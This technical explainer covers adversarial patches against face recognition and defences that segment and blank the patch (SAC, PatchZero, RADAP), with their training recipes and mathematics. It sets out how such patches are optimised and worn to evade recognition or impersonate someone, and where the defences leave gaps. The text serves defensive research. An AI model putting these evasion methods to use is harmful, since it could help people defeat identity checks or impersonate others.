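# Defending face recognition by segmenting and occluding adversarial patches

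## Adversarial patches and how a face is matched

An adversarial patch is a pattern that an attacker computes for one region of an image so that a machine-learning model gives the wrong output. On a face it can be a spectacle frame, a sticker on the forehead or the print on a cloth mask. Attackers use patches either for evasion (also called dodging or obfuscation), where the system fails to recognise the wearer, or for impersonation, where it mistakes the wearer for a specific person the attacker has chosen.

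One family of defences tries to find the patch before recognition starts. A neural network marks the pixels that look like part of a patch, software overwrites them with a constant colour, and the recogniser works from the rest of the face. Whether removing the attack is worth losing part of the face depends on how recognisers compare faces and how much of a face they need.

### From photograph to score

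Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Mask*, divide a camera-based recognition system into five steps: record, detect, align, embed and verify. A detector finds the face in a video frame and crops it. Alignment then shifts, turns and scales the crop until the eyes, nose and mouth sit at standard positions in a small image, 112 by 112 pixels for the recognisers they attacked. This step improves accuracy. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, cite a gain from 98.87% to 99.63% when the developers of FaceNet, a well-known recogniser, added alignment, which eliminated about two thirds of the errors.

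The recogniser itself is a deep neural network that reduces the aligned face to an embedding, a long vector of numbers. Training arranges these vectors so that two photographs of one person point in nearly the same direction and photographs of different people do not. The usual measure of agreement is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The system accepts a pair of faces as the same person if their score exceeds a threshold. Verification makes one such comparison, say between a traveller and a passport photograph. Identification compares the face with everyone on file and takes the highest score, and it still needs the threshold, because the person in front of the camera may not be on file at all.

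Systems that allow for strangers in this way do open-set recognition. Closed-set recognition is simpler, because the network chooses from a fixed list of known people and gives each name a probability, just as an image classifier chooses between "cat" and "dog". Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) test both kinds in *RADAP*, the fullest study of the find-and-blank defence on faces, and note that real systems are often open-set. Their closed-set recogniser covers 100 people, and they score it by plain accuracy.

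Open-set results need a different metric because the threshold is a choice. Raising it keeps out more impostors but also rejects more rightful users. Researchers therefore fix the false acceptance rate (FAR), the share of impostor pairs accepted, and report the true acceptance rate (TAR), the share of genuine pairs accepted at the same threshold. Suppose a test has 10,000 impostor pairs and 1,000 genuine ones. For a FAR of 0.001, the tester raises the threshold until only ten impostor pairs pass. If 980 genuine pairs still pass, the TAR is 98%. Komkov and Petiushko (2019), in *AdvHat*, note that the threshold for ArcFace, a widely used recogniser, rose from 0.328 to 0.823 on one benchmark as the permitted FAR tightened from one in ten to one in a thousand. A pair with a similarity of 0.5 would therefore be accepted at the looser FAR but rejected at the stricter one.

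The following invented scores show what a patch has to achieve when the threshold is 0.40. Anna's face at the camera scores 0.71 against her own enrolled photograph and 0.09 against Ben's, so the system accepts her as Anna and would reject her as Ben. She then puts on a patterned spectacle frame, which changes only a few per cent of the pixels, and her face scores 0.24 against her own photograph and 0.46 against Ben's. The system now rejects her as Anna (evasion) and would accept her as Ben (impersonation).

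Real patches are seldom so thorough. Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026), in *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, measured an impersonation patch against FaceNet. Average similarity to the target rose from 0.18 to 0.48, while similarity to the attacker's own face fell only from 0.75 to 0.69. Such a patch may well get its wearer past a system that checks only for the target, but a system that also had the attacker on file would probably still rank the attacker first. Even by the threshold test, the attack succeeded only 27% of the time.

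### The attack as an optimisation

Liu and colleagues write the attack in a form that covers all of these cases. Take a source photograph $x_s$ of the attacker and a binary mask $M$, equal to 1 where the patch will go and 0 elsewhere. The attack image $x_a$ must satisfy

$$x_a\odot(1-M)=x_s\odot(1-M),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Outside the patch, in other words, the two images are identical. Inside it the attacker looks for the colours that best serve one of four goals.

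| | Evasion | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| Closed set | Raise the cross-entropy loss for the attacker's true name | Lower the cross-entropy loss for the target's name |
| Open set | Lower the cosine similarity to the attacker's own reference embedding | Raise the cosine similarity to the target's embedding |

Cross-entropy loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to a name. The loss is about 0.1 when the probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01, so raising the loss for the true name makes the correct answer less probable.

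The RADAP paper reverses the objectives in the open-set row. Liu and colleagues call cosine similarity a distance measure, and they maximise it for evasion and minimise it for impersonation. That would be right for a distance, but their formula gives a similarity, so an attacker who maximised it against his own face would only become easier to recognise. The reversal is presumably a slip of notation, since their attacks do lower the acceptance of genuine pairs. Zolfi and colleagues and Claudel and colleagues both state evasion as lowering the similarity.

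The standard way to solve such a problem is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker feeds the current image to the recogniser and computes the gradient of the goal with respect to every pixel, which shows whether making that pixel slightly brighter or darker would help. He then changes every pixel inside the mask by a small fixed amount in the helpful direction. If this takes a pixel outside the permitted range, he moves it to the nearest permitted value, which is the projection step. He then repeats the procedure on the new image.

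By default, Liu and colleagues change pixels in 100 steps of 0.007, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and cap the total change at 0.3. If the cap applies to each pixel separately, as is usual with this kind of step, a pixel that keeps changing in the same direction reaches it after 43 steps. A printed sticker has no such cap and can be any colour the printer can produce. The study's digital patches are therefore milder than a real sticker, because a trace of the original skin remains, but the attacker's task is also easier because the pixels reach the recogniser without passing through a camera.

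PGD uses the recogniser's gradient, so the attacker needs access to the recogniser's internals. Researchers call this the white-box setting. In the black-box setting, the attacker has at most the system's outputs, but can compute the patch on a different recogniser, and such patches often transfer. An attacker who also knows about the defence can include it in the optimisation, which is a much harder test of the defence.

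### Patches that people have worn

An attacker facing a camera can change what he wears but cannot edit the image's pixels directly. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues found that an attack allowed to alter the entire face digitally always succeeded, with an average change of only 1.7 per pixel. But printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9, enough to obscure such a small change. They therefore confined the attack to a spectacle frame covering about 6.5% of the image and let the colours there change freely. They optimised the pattern over many photographs of the wearer, slightly shifting and tilting the frame at each step, and penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels and colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Each frame cost about 22 US cents to print.

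Three of the researchers wore the frames. Against a classifier trained to recognize ten people, they evaded recognition in 100%, 97% and 80% of images, the last only after the wearer switched to a larger frame. Against one trained on 143 people, all three evaded recognition in every image. Impersonation was less consistent. One man passed for the actress Milla Jovovich in 88% of his images, while another passed for Clive Owen in 16%. When a match also had to clear a confidence threshold, those rates fell to 48% and zero. The tests used closed-set recognition and three wearers with neutral expressions in a room without exterior windows, so they show that the attack is possible but give little evidence of how often it would work in the street.

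Komkov and Petiushko moved to open-set recognition, using a rectangle of printed paper on a hat. During optimisation, they bent the sticker along a parabola and tilted it back to match how it would sit on a real hat. In tests on ten people, the sticker usually cut the similarity to the wearer's own photograph by more than 0.5, and the final score stayed above 0.2 in only one case. The two weaker results came from children under ten, whose similarity was lower to begin with. The patterns tended to look like raised eyebrows. They did not quote a success rate because it would depend on the similarity threshold.

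Both of these attacks need a new pattern for each wearer. Zolfi and colleagues removed that limit by optimising a single pattern over 100 people and printing it on a fabric face mask. In their surveillance-camera trial, the system identified 3.34% of the participants who wore it, against at least 83.34% with every other mask they tried. They also found that an ordinary blue mask, with no adversarial pattern, reduced the average similarity to a person's unmasked reference from 0.732 to 0.399. Covering the lower half of a face greatly reduces similarity whatever the cover looks like, and a defence that blanks out an adversarial mask still leaves the recogniser with only the upper half.

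*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) reports the most useful recent trial. The patch is a grey, symmetrical rectangle worn on the forehead and designed without gradients. A program adds random soft-edged (Gaussian) blobs in batches, checks the similarity scores from an ArcFace model, keeps the blob that lowers them most, and repeats the process for about 10,000 queries or more. Ten people then wore the printed patch and walked towards a camera while moving their heads naturally. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames, depending on the lighting and the database of other faces. FaceNet, which was not used to design the patch, misidentified them in 92% to 99%.

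These are high figures, but the table that reports them has no row for the same ten people without the patch. It also lists outdoor daylight, while the paper's section on limitations speaks of indoor conditions only. The digital tests have better controls. On the standard benchmark Labeled Faces in the Wild the patch defeated ArcFace for 80.7% of pairs, where a featureless rectangle in the same place managed 2.3%. For FaceNet the patch reached 86.4%, the rectangle 15.9%, and a piece of somebody else's forehead 68.2%. So with ArcFace the pattern does nearly all the damage, and a defence that blanked it perfectly might recover nearly everything. With FaceNet some of the loss would remain, because that recogniser tolerates a covered forehead less well. (The results table calls the rectangle grey and the text calls it noise; the inference is cleaner if it was grey.)

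Attackers can also display the patch on a phone held near the mouth, as Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) did in *From Pixels to Reality*. With five volunteers and a commercial recognition camera, their best version made the camera output a wrong identity in 56% of trials. The best of three earlier attacks reached 28%, but the researchers displayed those on the phone too, and two of the three came from work on physical attacks with other media. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) lists many more wearable designs, including AdvSticker, which relies on where ordinary decorative stickers are placed on the face. Such stickers have little that looks abnormal, which makes them harder to detect for any defence that recognises patches by their appearance.

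*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the International Joint Conference on Biometrics that provides a common benchmark. All the attacks were digital and were computed on a different model from the entrants' recognisers. One of them, PI-FGSM, which the organisers describe as putting its noise in small localised patches, achieved evasion in 28% to 41% of attempts against the four ranked entries and impersonation in 14% to 20% against the best three. The organisers conclude that evasion is easier than impersonation against every team's entry. Their table shows an exception for the last-placed entry, but that entry had an error rate of 39% on clean faces and hardly worked as a recogniser.

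A plain grid of black lines over the face, made without optimisation, succeeded in 54% to 73% of attempts in the contest, more than PI-FGSM did against any entry. This is the contest's more worrying result for the find-and-blank approach, because recognisers can evidently fail on missing pixels alone. The ranked entrants relied on blurring, image restoration or adversarial training, and none tried to locate and blank the attacked region.

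### Finding the patch and blanking it

The defence adds a stage between alignment and embedding. A patch segmenter, trained beforehand on faces with known patches, assigns each pixel of the aligned image a probability of belonging to a patch. Pixels above a cut-off, 0.5 in RADAP, form the patch mask. The system occludes these pixels by overwriting them with a constant, so that they carry no information, and then computes the embedding or class probabilities from the altered image as usual. If the mask is right, the attacker's pattern no longer affects the score, and the recogniser is left with the familiar problem of recognising a partly covered face. If the mask misses some of the patch, the remainder can still affect the score. If it covers unaltered skin, the recogniser loses information that would help it identify an honest user.

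Liu and colleagues compare this with several other defences. JPEG compression re-encodes the whole image, and the loss of fine detail is meant to weaken the patch. Local gradient smoothing (LGS) damps the image wherever neighbouring pixels differ sharply, on the assumption that patches concentrate high-frequency noise. Defense against Occlusion Attacks (DOA), a form of adversarial training, trains the recogniser on faces that already carry adversarial patches and removes nothing when the system is in use. PatchCleanser blanks out one part of the image after another, in two rounds, and compares the classifier's outputs, which gives a provable guarantee for patches up to a stated size. Segment and Complete (SAC) is the most similar because it also segments the patch and blanks it out, but it extends the segmented region to an expected kind of shape.

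PatchCleanser compares a classifier's answers, which requires a fixed list of names. A segmenter changes only the picture, so it can be used before any recogniser, including an open-set one. However, the designer loses the guarantee of robustness because the segmenter is itself a neural network, which Liu and colleagues concede makes robustness hard to prove.

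## How a segmentation network is trained to find patch pixels

A patch segmenter estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a patch, so it returns 12,544 probabilities for an aligned face of 112 by 112 pixels. It learns what patches look like from examples, each of which pairs an attacked image with the correct mask. The masks are easy to make because whoever trains the segmenter places the patches and knows exactly which pixels they cover.

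Training also needs a measure of how wrong a predicted map is. The standard choice is binary cross-entropy, which works like the loss for names in closed-set recognition but has only two options per pixel. Let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ belongs to the patch and 0 if it does not, and let $\hat M_{ij}$ be the predicted probability. The loss for that pixel is

$$\ell_{ij}=-\left[M_{ij}\log\hat M_{ij}+(1-M_{ij})\log(1-\hat M_{ij})\right].$$

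One of the two terms is always zero, and the other is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. The training program adds up the loss over the image and changes the network's weights in small steps, in the direction that lowers the total.

So far this is ordinary image segmentation. But the attacker chooses the patch after the network is trained, and it need not resemble the training examples. The training recipes for SAC, PatchZero and RADAP differ mainly in how they produce those examples, and only RADAP's was designed for faces.

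### From image to probability map

SAC and RADAP both use a U-Net, a design that Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox introduced in 2015 for biomedical images. It is built mainly from convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image. Each filter responds to one local pattern, such as an edge or a speckle of colour. The first half of the network alternates these layers with steps that halve the image's width and height. There are usually four such steps, which shrink a 112-pixel-wide face to a grid seven cells wide, with each cell summarising a large area of the face. This grid is enough to detect that something on the forehead does not belong there, but it is too coarse to show where it ends.

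The second half of the U-Net enlarges the grid step by step back to full size. At each step, it receives a copy of the maps of the same size from the first half, which still contain the fine detail. These skip connections let the network combine information about a whole region with the exact position of its border. A final layer turns the result into one probability per pixel.

### SAC: attacking the detector, then the segmenter

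In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) built SAC to protect object detectors, which are networks that draw boxes around objects in a photograph and label them. (Jiang Liu, the first author, is not the Xiaoliang Liu who led the work on RADAP.) The SAC team trained its segmentation network in two phases.

In the first phase, the researchers used PGD to attack the detector itself and saved 55,000 attacked images for each of two datasets, COCO (everyday photographs) and xView (overhead imagery). Each image had one square patch of 100 by 100 pixels, and the attack could change the pixels inside it to any colour. For each dataset, they trained on 50,000 images and used the other 5,000 to monitor progress. During training, each attacked image had a 30% chance of being replaced by its clean original, so the segmenter also had to learn when to return an empty mask. Five passes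 through the data took about three hours on a single graphics processor.

A segmenter trained this way has seen only patches that ignore it. An attacker who has a copy can look for a patch that it misses, and the second phase, which the SAC paper calls self-adversarial training, prepares it for that search. For an image $x$ and a location $l$, the program looks for the patch $P$ that the current segmenter $PS_\theta$ handles worst:

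$$\hat P(x,l)=\arg\max_{P}\ \mathcal L_{\mathrm{BCE}}\big(PS_\theta(A(x,l,P)),\,M\big).$$

Here $A$ pastes the patch into the image, $M$ is the true mask, and $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{BCE}}$ is the pixel loss from above, summed over the image. PGD solves this problem too, in 200 steps. The segmenter then trains on a weighted sum of the loss on the clean image (weight 0.3) and the loss on the image with the worst-case patch (weight 0.7). Because the loss covers every pixel, a patch can raise it by making the segmenter miss patch pixels or flag pixels outside the patch, and training penalises both errors.

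This second phase does not use the detector. Each attack therefore takes less computation, because the segmenter is a much smaller network, although one pass still took ten graphics processors about eight hours on COCO and four on xView. This phase also needs no labels for what is in the picture. The trained segmenter can be used with more than one detector. Liu, Levine and colleagues put it in front of a second one, SSD, without retraining the segmenter.

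Patches made without the detector may not fool any detector, but training on them is stricter than the real threat, because an attacker has to fool both networks with one patch, which is harder than fooling the segmenter alone. The results on COCO support this. Under attacks that took the defence into account, the second phase raised the detector's mean average precision, a combined score for finding and naming objects, from 18.7% to 40.5% with 100-pixel patches, although on xView it rose only from 11.1% to 15.4%. The full system adds shape completion, which extends the predicted mask to cover a whole square.

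Photographs of printed patches needed a different procedure because the correct masks are not known in advance. Liu, Levine and colleagues started from APRICOT, a collection of 1,011 photographs showing sixty printed patches, and had three annotators trace the patches by hand. They used a larger U-Net, with 64 filters in its first layer instead of 16, and trained it for 100 passes on 742 photographs. On the 138 photographs of the development set, the share of attacks that made the detector report the attacker's chosen object fell from 7.97% to 2.17%. That would be a drop from eleven photographs to three, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small. The labelling effort probably explains why training on digitally pasted patches is much more common.

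### PatchZero: attacking both networks at once

Xu, Xiao and colleagues, in *PatchZero* (2023), wanted a segmenter that would work in front of image classifiers, object detectors and video classifiers. They used a PSPNet, which pools features over grids of several sizes so that the prediction for each pixel can use both near and distant context. It is built on a ResNet-50, a common image network, pretrained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. Unlike in SAC and RADAP, each output value is the probability that an attacker has *not* altered the pixel, so zeros in the mask mark the patch.

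Half of the training images are clean and half carry a patch. In the first stage, the attack uses only the gradient of the downstream model, which is the classifier or detector that the segmenter is meant to protect. The second stage starts once the segmenter begins to do well on these patches, and the attack then runs through the segmenter and the downstream model together. Every training step computes new patches against the latest weights.

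Attacking the two networks jointly is difficult because a cut-off at 0.5 between them turns probabilities into a mask of zeros and ones. A tiny change in a pixel's probability almost never moves it across the cut-off, so the mask doesn't change and the gradient through this step is zero. The attack therefore uses backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which keeps the hard cut-off when computing the output but replaces it with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, when computing the gradient.

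Xu and colleagues leave the joint attack for the second stage because an untrained segmenter's gradients are more or less random. An attack that followed them would yield poor patches, from which the segmenter could learn little. They write that this order greatly speeds up training and makes the segmenter more robust. The argument is plausible, but they report no run that begins with joint attacks, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

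A more basic worry is that training may never settle, since the attacker can always respond to the segmenter's last update. The patches did change during the second stage, becoming more colourful and finer-grained than those aimed at the downstream model alone. The segmenter still found nearly all of their pixels, at least in the setting where the researchers counted them. On RESISC-45, a set of aerial scenes 256 pixels wide, it found 99.8% of patch pixels when the patches were optimized against the downstream model alone and 98.8% when they were optimized against the segmenter too. A patch in this test covers 9% of the image, or about 5,900 pixels, so the number missed rose from roughly 12 to 71. On clean images, the segmenter wrongly flagged about five pixels in a million, or one pixel in every three images.

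Even seventy missed pixels may matter. Xu and colleagues observed that uncovered patch pixels, especially along the border, could still affect the classifier, so they widen the predicted mask by a few pixels before using it. RADAP addresses the same weakness during training.

### RADAP: drawing random shapes

Neither SAC nor PatchZero trains on the kinds of shapes that people wear on their faces. A square is a poor substitute for a spectacle frame, which is thin and has two large holes. To address this, Liu and colleagues' RADAP draws a new irregular shape, called an F-mask, for each training patch.

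They took the recipe from *FMix* (Harris, Marcu and colleagues, 2020), which used it for a different purpose, to improve ordinary image classifiers. FMix cuts a piece out of one training picture and pastes it into another. An earlier method, CutMix, did this with rectangles. Harris and colleagues wanted random shapes with much more variety, but they also wanted neighbouring pixels to come mostly from the same picture, which rules out a random scatter of dots.

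Their solution uses the fact that any image is a sum of waves, some broad and some fine. The discrete Fourier transform lists the strength and position of each wave as a complex number, and the inverse transform rebuilds the image from the list. To draw a mask, the program makes up a list and applies the inverse transform to turn it into an image.

1. It fills a grid $Z$, as large as the face image, with random complex numbers. The real and imaginary part of each come from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
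2. It divides each number by $f^{\delta}$, where $f$ is the frequency of the corresponding wave and $\delta$ is a fixed power. Fine waves have high frequencies, so this step weakens them.
3. It applies the inverse Fourier transform and keeps the real part,

$$G=\Re\left(\mathcal F^{-1}\left(\frac{Z}{f^{\delta}}\right)\right),$$

which is a grey image of soft light and dark areas, rather like a blurred photograph of clouds.

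4. It sets the brightest share $\lambda$ of the pixels to 1 and the rest to 0.

(At frequency zero the second step would divide by zero. But that component only adds one constant to the whole image and cannot change which pixels are brightest, so a programmer can put any finite number there.)

The power $\delta$ controls how smooth the shapes are. With $\delta=0$, every wave keeps its strength, and the mask is a scatter of separate pixels. With $\delta=3$, doubling a wave's frequency cuts its strength to an eighth, so the broad waves dominate and the mask consists of one or a few large blobs, sometimes with holes. Harris and colleagues chose 3 after tests in which classification accuracy dropped for powers below 2 and changed little for powers above 2. Liu and colleagues do not give the value they used, which matters more for them than it did for FMix because it determines whether the training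 set includes shapes as narrow as a spectacle frame.

The share $\lambda$ fixes the size of the patch. RADAP draws it uniformly at random between 0.02 and 0.3 for training patches. At $\lambda=0.1$ the mask marks about 1,254 of the 12,544 pixels. It marks about 251 at the lower limit and about 3,763 at the upper limit. The spectacle frames of Sharif and colleagues cover about 6.5% of the image, well inside this range. A cloth mask over the lower half of a closely cropped face may well exceed the upper limit.

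### RADAP: filling the shapes

An F-mask is only an outline. To turn it into an adversarial patch, which they call an F-patch, Liu and colleagues run PGD inside it, starting from the unaltered face:

$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi\Big(x^{(t)}+M\odot\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}(F(x^{(t)}),y_s)\big)\Big).$$

This is the closed-set evasion attack described earlier, with the F-mask as $M$. Here $F$ is the recogniser, $y_s$ is the attacker's true name, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection.

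The number of steps is also random, from 1 to 1,000. Liu and colleagues vary it because a patch stopped early should look different from a finished one, but it is less clear how much variety this adds. If the training patches use the study's default settings, a pixel can reach its cap in 43 steps, and only about 4% of patches stop sooner. The segmenter is therefore trained on a few very faint patches, the faintest changed by less than two of the 255 brightness levels, and a large majority that have had time to reach full strength. Those can still differ in pattern because the gradient changes as the attack proceeds.

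Every training patch is made for evasion, so the segmenter is not given impersonation patches until it is tested. All the training patches attack the same MobileFaceNet, a compact closed-set recogniser for faces from the VGGFace2 dataset. Liu and colleagues had trained this recogniser with FCutout, their method for making it tolerate partly blanked faces. Unlike SAC's second phase and PatchZero's second stage, RADAP's training includes no patches designed to avoid detection by the segmenter. To handle such patches, RADAP relies on split and fill, which changes the mask after the segmenter has produced it.

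### Giving the border more weight

Ordinary cross-entropy treats every pixel alike, which makes the border of a patch unimportant. There are few border pixels, and they are also the hardest to judge, because each one has both skin and patch among its neighbours. A segmenter can get nearly all the others right, achieve a low loss and still leave a rim of the attack uncovered. RADAP replaces the plain loss with an edge-aware version,

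$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{EBCE}}=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}e^{\beta(\nabla M)_{ij}}\,\ell_{ij},$$

in which $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the image, $\ell_{ij}$ is the pixel loss from the start of this section, $\nabla M$ measures how abruptly the true mask changes at that pixel, and $\beta$ is a setting equal to 1 in the experiments.

To compute $\nabla M$, the program uses the Sobel operator, a pair of three-by-three grids of numbers that dates from 1968. One grid detects change from left to right:

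$$S_x=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\2&0&-2\\1&0&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The other, $S_y$, is the same grid turned on its side and detects change from top to bottom. The program lays each grid over a pixel and its eight neighbours, multiplies the overlapping numbers and adds the products. It then combines the two sums as $\sqrt{s_x^2+s_y^2}$.

For a pixel just inside the straight left-hand edge of a patch, the mask is 0 in the column to its left and 1 in its own column and the one to its right. The left column contributes nothing to $s_x$ because the mask is 0 there, the middle column contributes nothing because the middle column of $S_x$ is all zeros, and the right column contributes $-1-2-1=-4$. The mask doesn't change from top to bottom, so $s_y=0$ and the magnitude is 4. The pixel's loss therefore has a weight of $e^4\approx 55$. The skin pixel just across the edge has the same weight, while a pixel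 deep inside the patch or far out on the cheek has magnitude 0 and weight 1. A patch pixel at a right-angled corner has a magnitude of about 4.24 and a weight of about 70.

As printed, the formula makes training put much more weight on pixels near a patch's border. For a square patch of 35 by 35 pixels, close in area to an F-mask with $\lambda=0.1$, the 280 pixels just inside and outside the border make up about 2% of the image but receive about 55% of the total weight. A ragged blob of the same area has a longer border, which receives an even larger share. If the program first scales the magnitudes to lie between 0 and 1, which the RADAP paper does not mention, the largest weight is only $e\approx 2.7$ and the emphasis is mild.

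Because the heavy weights apply on both sides of the edge, the loss penalizes a mask that spills onto the skin as much as one that stops short. This balance is debatable for security, since a rim of uncovered patch can still influence the match, while covering a rim of skin does little harm. PatchZero widens the mask, deliberately erring toward covering too much. In RADAP's tests, the edge-aware loss made a large difference when the training patches were rectangles but added only a fraction of a percentage point when they were F-patches.

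Liu and colleagues train the network by stochastic gradient descent, with a learning rate that starts at 0.1 and declines along a cosine curve. In both the 2023 preprint and the journal version, equation 10, which gives the cut-off at 0.5, contains the symbol for the recogniser. The symbol must be meant for the segmenter, because a recogniser returns names or an embedding rather than a map of pixels.

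### What each recipe assumes about the patch

| | SAC | PatchZero | RADAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of training patches | Squares | Squares and other rectangles | Random blobs |
| Permitted change in colour | Unlimited | Up to 0.3 or 1.0, depending on the attack | Up to 0.3 by default |
| Target of the attack | Detector, then segmenter alone | Downstream model, then both together | One face recogniser |
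| Clean images in training | 30% | Half | None mentioned |

Shape is the least rigid of these assumptions, at least for solid patches. A segmenter classifies pixels by their surroundings and can recognise a patch's texture whatever its outline. Liu, Levine and colleagues found that SAC, trained on squares, remained robust against circles, triangles, diamonds and ellipses of the same area. PatchZero, also trained on squares, was tested on a mixture of diamonds, octagons and rectangles. The detector it protected scored 20.67% on these attacks, compared with zero without the defence and 27.33% on clean images. But none of these shapes has holes or thin parts, so the results are weak evidence of how well a segmenter would find spectacle frames.

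The limit on colour change determines how visible the training patches are. SAC was trained on patches with no such limit, and it protected less well as Liu, Levine and colleagues made the test patches fainter, though it still did better than no defence. Training on subtle patches seems to transfer better. Xu and colleagues used ImageNet photographs to train separate segmenters on different attacks, then tested each on the other attacks as well as its own. The segmenter trained on the Carlini-Wagner attack, whose patches stand out least, kept accuracy near 81% against two PGD-type attacks and at 77% against Carlini-Wagner patches. The segmenters trained on the PGD-type attacks reached 80% to 81% against such attacks but only 67% to 72% against Carlini-Wagner patches.

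This is mildly encouraging for RADAP. Its training patches keep a trace of the skin beneath them, so a printed sticker with stronger colours should be easier to find. This is a guess, because the Carlini-Wagner attack differs from PGD in method as well as strength, and RADAP's own tests use the cap of 0.3 by default.

RADAP's segmenter appears to be trained without clean faces, so no training image has an empty mask as its correct answer. The images still contain plenty of ordinary skin, hair and background, because even the largest blob leaves 70% of each one unaltered. The lack of clean faces could have led to false alarms on honest users, but adding the segmenter lowers accuracy on RADAP's clean test faces by only 0.09 percentage points.

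All three recipes share an assumption that is harder to dismiss. They train on patches made by gradient attacks on digital images, and such patches tend to look alike. Xu and colleagues start from this assumption, describing adversarial patches as "highly textured" and unlike natural images, but they also show that PatchZero missed a patch whose texture resembled the background. On faces, the forehead patch of Kaznacheev and colleagues could well be missed too, because its soft grey blobs have little of the fine coloured noise that PGD produces. Liu and colleagues suggest that more varied training data would make patch recognition more robust. More training would not help much with decorative stickers, however, because a segmenter that learned to flag them would also flag the same stickers on people who meant no harm.

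## From predicted mask to occluded face to match score

The earlier invented example of Anna shows how a probability map leads to a match score. Her patterned spectacle frame made the system reject her as herself and accept her as Ben at a threshold of 0.40. Suppose the frame covers 6.5% of the aligned image, about 815 pixels.

SAC, PatchZero and RADAP all threshold the probability map at 0.5, although a lower threshold would make sense if missing a patch pixel does more harm than losing a skin pixel. All three instead correct the mask afterwards. PatchZero widens it by a few pixels. SAC and RADAP use more elaborate corrections, which fail in different ways.

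### Completing an assumed shape

Liu, Levine and colleagues' shape completion for SAC starts from the assumption that the attacker uses one square patch. Let $M$ be the true mask of a square with side $s$, and $\hat M_{PS}$ the mask from the segmenter. The Hamming distance $d_H$ between them is the number of pixels on which they disagree, whether the segmenter missed a patch pixel or marked a skin pixel. If

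$$\frac{d_H(\hat M_{PS},M)}{s^2}\le\gamma,$$

the completed mask covers every pixel of the patch. The tolerance $\gamma$ is the permitted number of errors as a share of the patch's area.

To achieve this, the program tries a square at every position in the image. It keeps each square that would satisfy the condition if it were the true patch, then blanks all the kept squares. The true patch must be among them. No smaller mask would give the same guarantee, because any of the kept squares might be the true patch.

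A patch of 30 by 30 pixels has 900 pixels, so a tolerance of 0.2 permits 180 errors. A first mask that misses 120 patch pixels and wrongly marks 50 on the skin has 170 errors and passes. The tolerance also causes the final mask to cover some skin around the patch. Even if the first mask is perfect, a square shifted three pixels left, right, up or down differs from it at 180 pixels and also qualifies, so the final mask extends three pixels beyond the patch on every side.

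A defender seldom knows the size of the patch, so Liu, Levine and colleagues run the procedure for several sizes (25, 50, 75 and 100 pixels for the overhead images, with 125 added for everyday photographs) and combine the results. They also found the method very sensitive to $\gamma$, so the program tries increasing values, starting with 0.10, 0.37 and 0.56 and reaching about 0.994 in the fifteenth round. It stops as soon as a round produces a mask, and if none does, it treats the image as clean.

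This search leaves a gap in the guarantee. Suppose the patch is 50 pixels wide and the segmenter marks only a 25-pixel square in one corner of it. A 25-pixel candidate matches perfectly in the first round, so the search stops and leaves nearly three quarters of the patch uncovered. The search would have had to reach a tolerance of 0.75 to include the true square. The guarantee therefore holds only for the tolerance at which the search stops. The last round can instead cover too much. Four marked pixels in a tight cluster are enough to blank a 48-by-48 block, which is under 1% of a 500-by-500 photograph but would be 18% of an aligned face.

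The assumption of a single square matters even more on faces. If the segmenter marks $F$ pixels in total and $I$ of them lie inside a candidate square, the distance is

$$d_H=(s^2-I)+(F-I)=s^2+F-2I.$$

The tolerance is always below 1, so the distance must be less than $s^2$, which requires $I>F/2$. This means a square qualifies only if it contains more than half of all the marked pixels. If there are two equal stickers, one on each cheek, a square that covers only one of them doesn't qualify, even if the segmenter has found both perfectly. The program then returns either nothing or one large square that stretches across both. The pixels of Anna's frame are spread along two thin loops, so only a square wide enough to hide much of her face can contain more than half of them.

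When the shape is unknown, Liu, Levine and colleagues blank the union of the completed mask and the segmenter's original mask. This blanks everything the segmenter found, but the guarantee no longer covers what it missed. For images with several patches, the RADAP experiments include a version of SAC that is given the number of patches in advance. Liu and colleagues point out that a real defender often would not know this number.

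### Split and fill

RADAP's split and fill makes no assumption about shape or number. It divides the mask into a grid of $n$ by $n$ cells and decides about each cell separately. With the default $n=8$, a face of 112 by 112 pixels has 64 cells, each 14 pixels wide with 196 pixels. The program counts the marked pixels in a cell and compares the count with a threshold equal to the cell's side, here 14. If the count is 15 or more, it marks the whole cell. If the count is 14 or fewer, it clears the whole cell. (The printed algorithm uses the column limit as the upper end of both sums, where one of them must need the row limit.)

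The rule makes a patch hard to hide, because an attacker must make the segmenter miss at least 182 of the 196 pixels in a cell that the patch fully covers to keep that cell visible to the recogniser. In RADAP's test of an attack on both the segmenter and the recogniser, split and fill raised accuracy with spectacle-shaped patches from 16% to 83%.

Blanking whole cells covers much more than the patch itself when the patch is thin. If Anna's frame runs through two rows of eight cells and leaves at least 15 marked pixels in each cell, the program blanks all 16 cells, or 3,136 pixels. That is a quarter of the image and nearly four times the area of the frame. Much of the excess covers the eyes behind the lenses, which the segmenter had correctly left unmarked.

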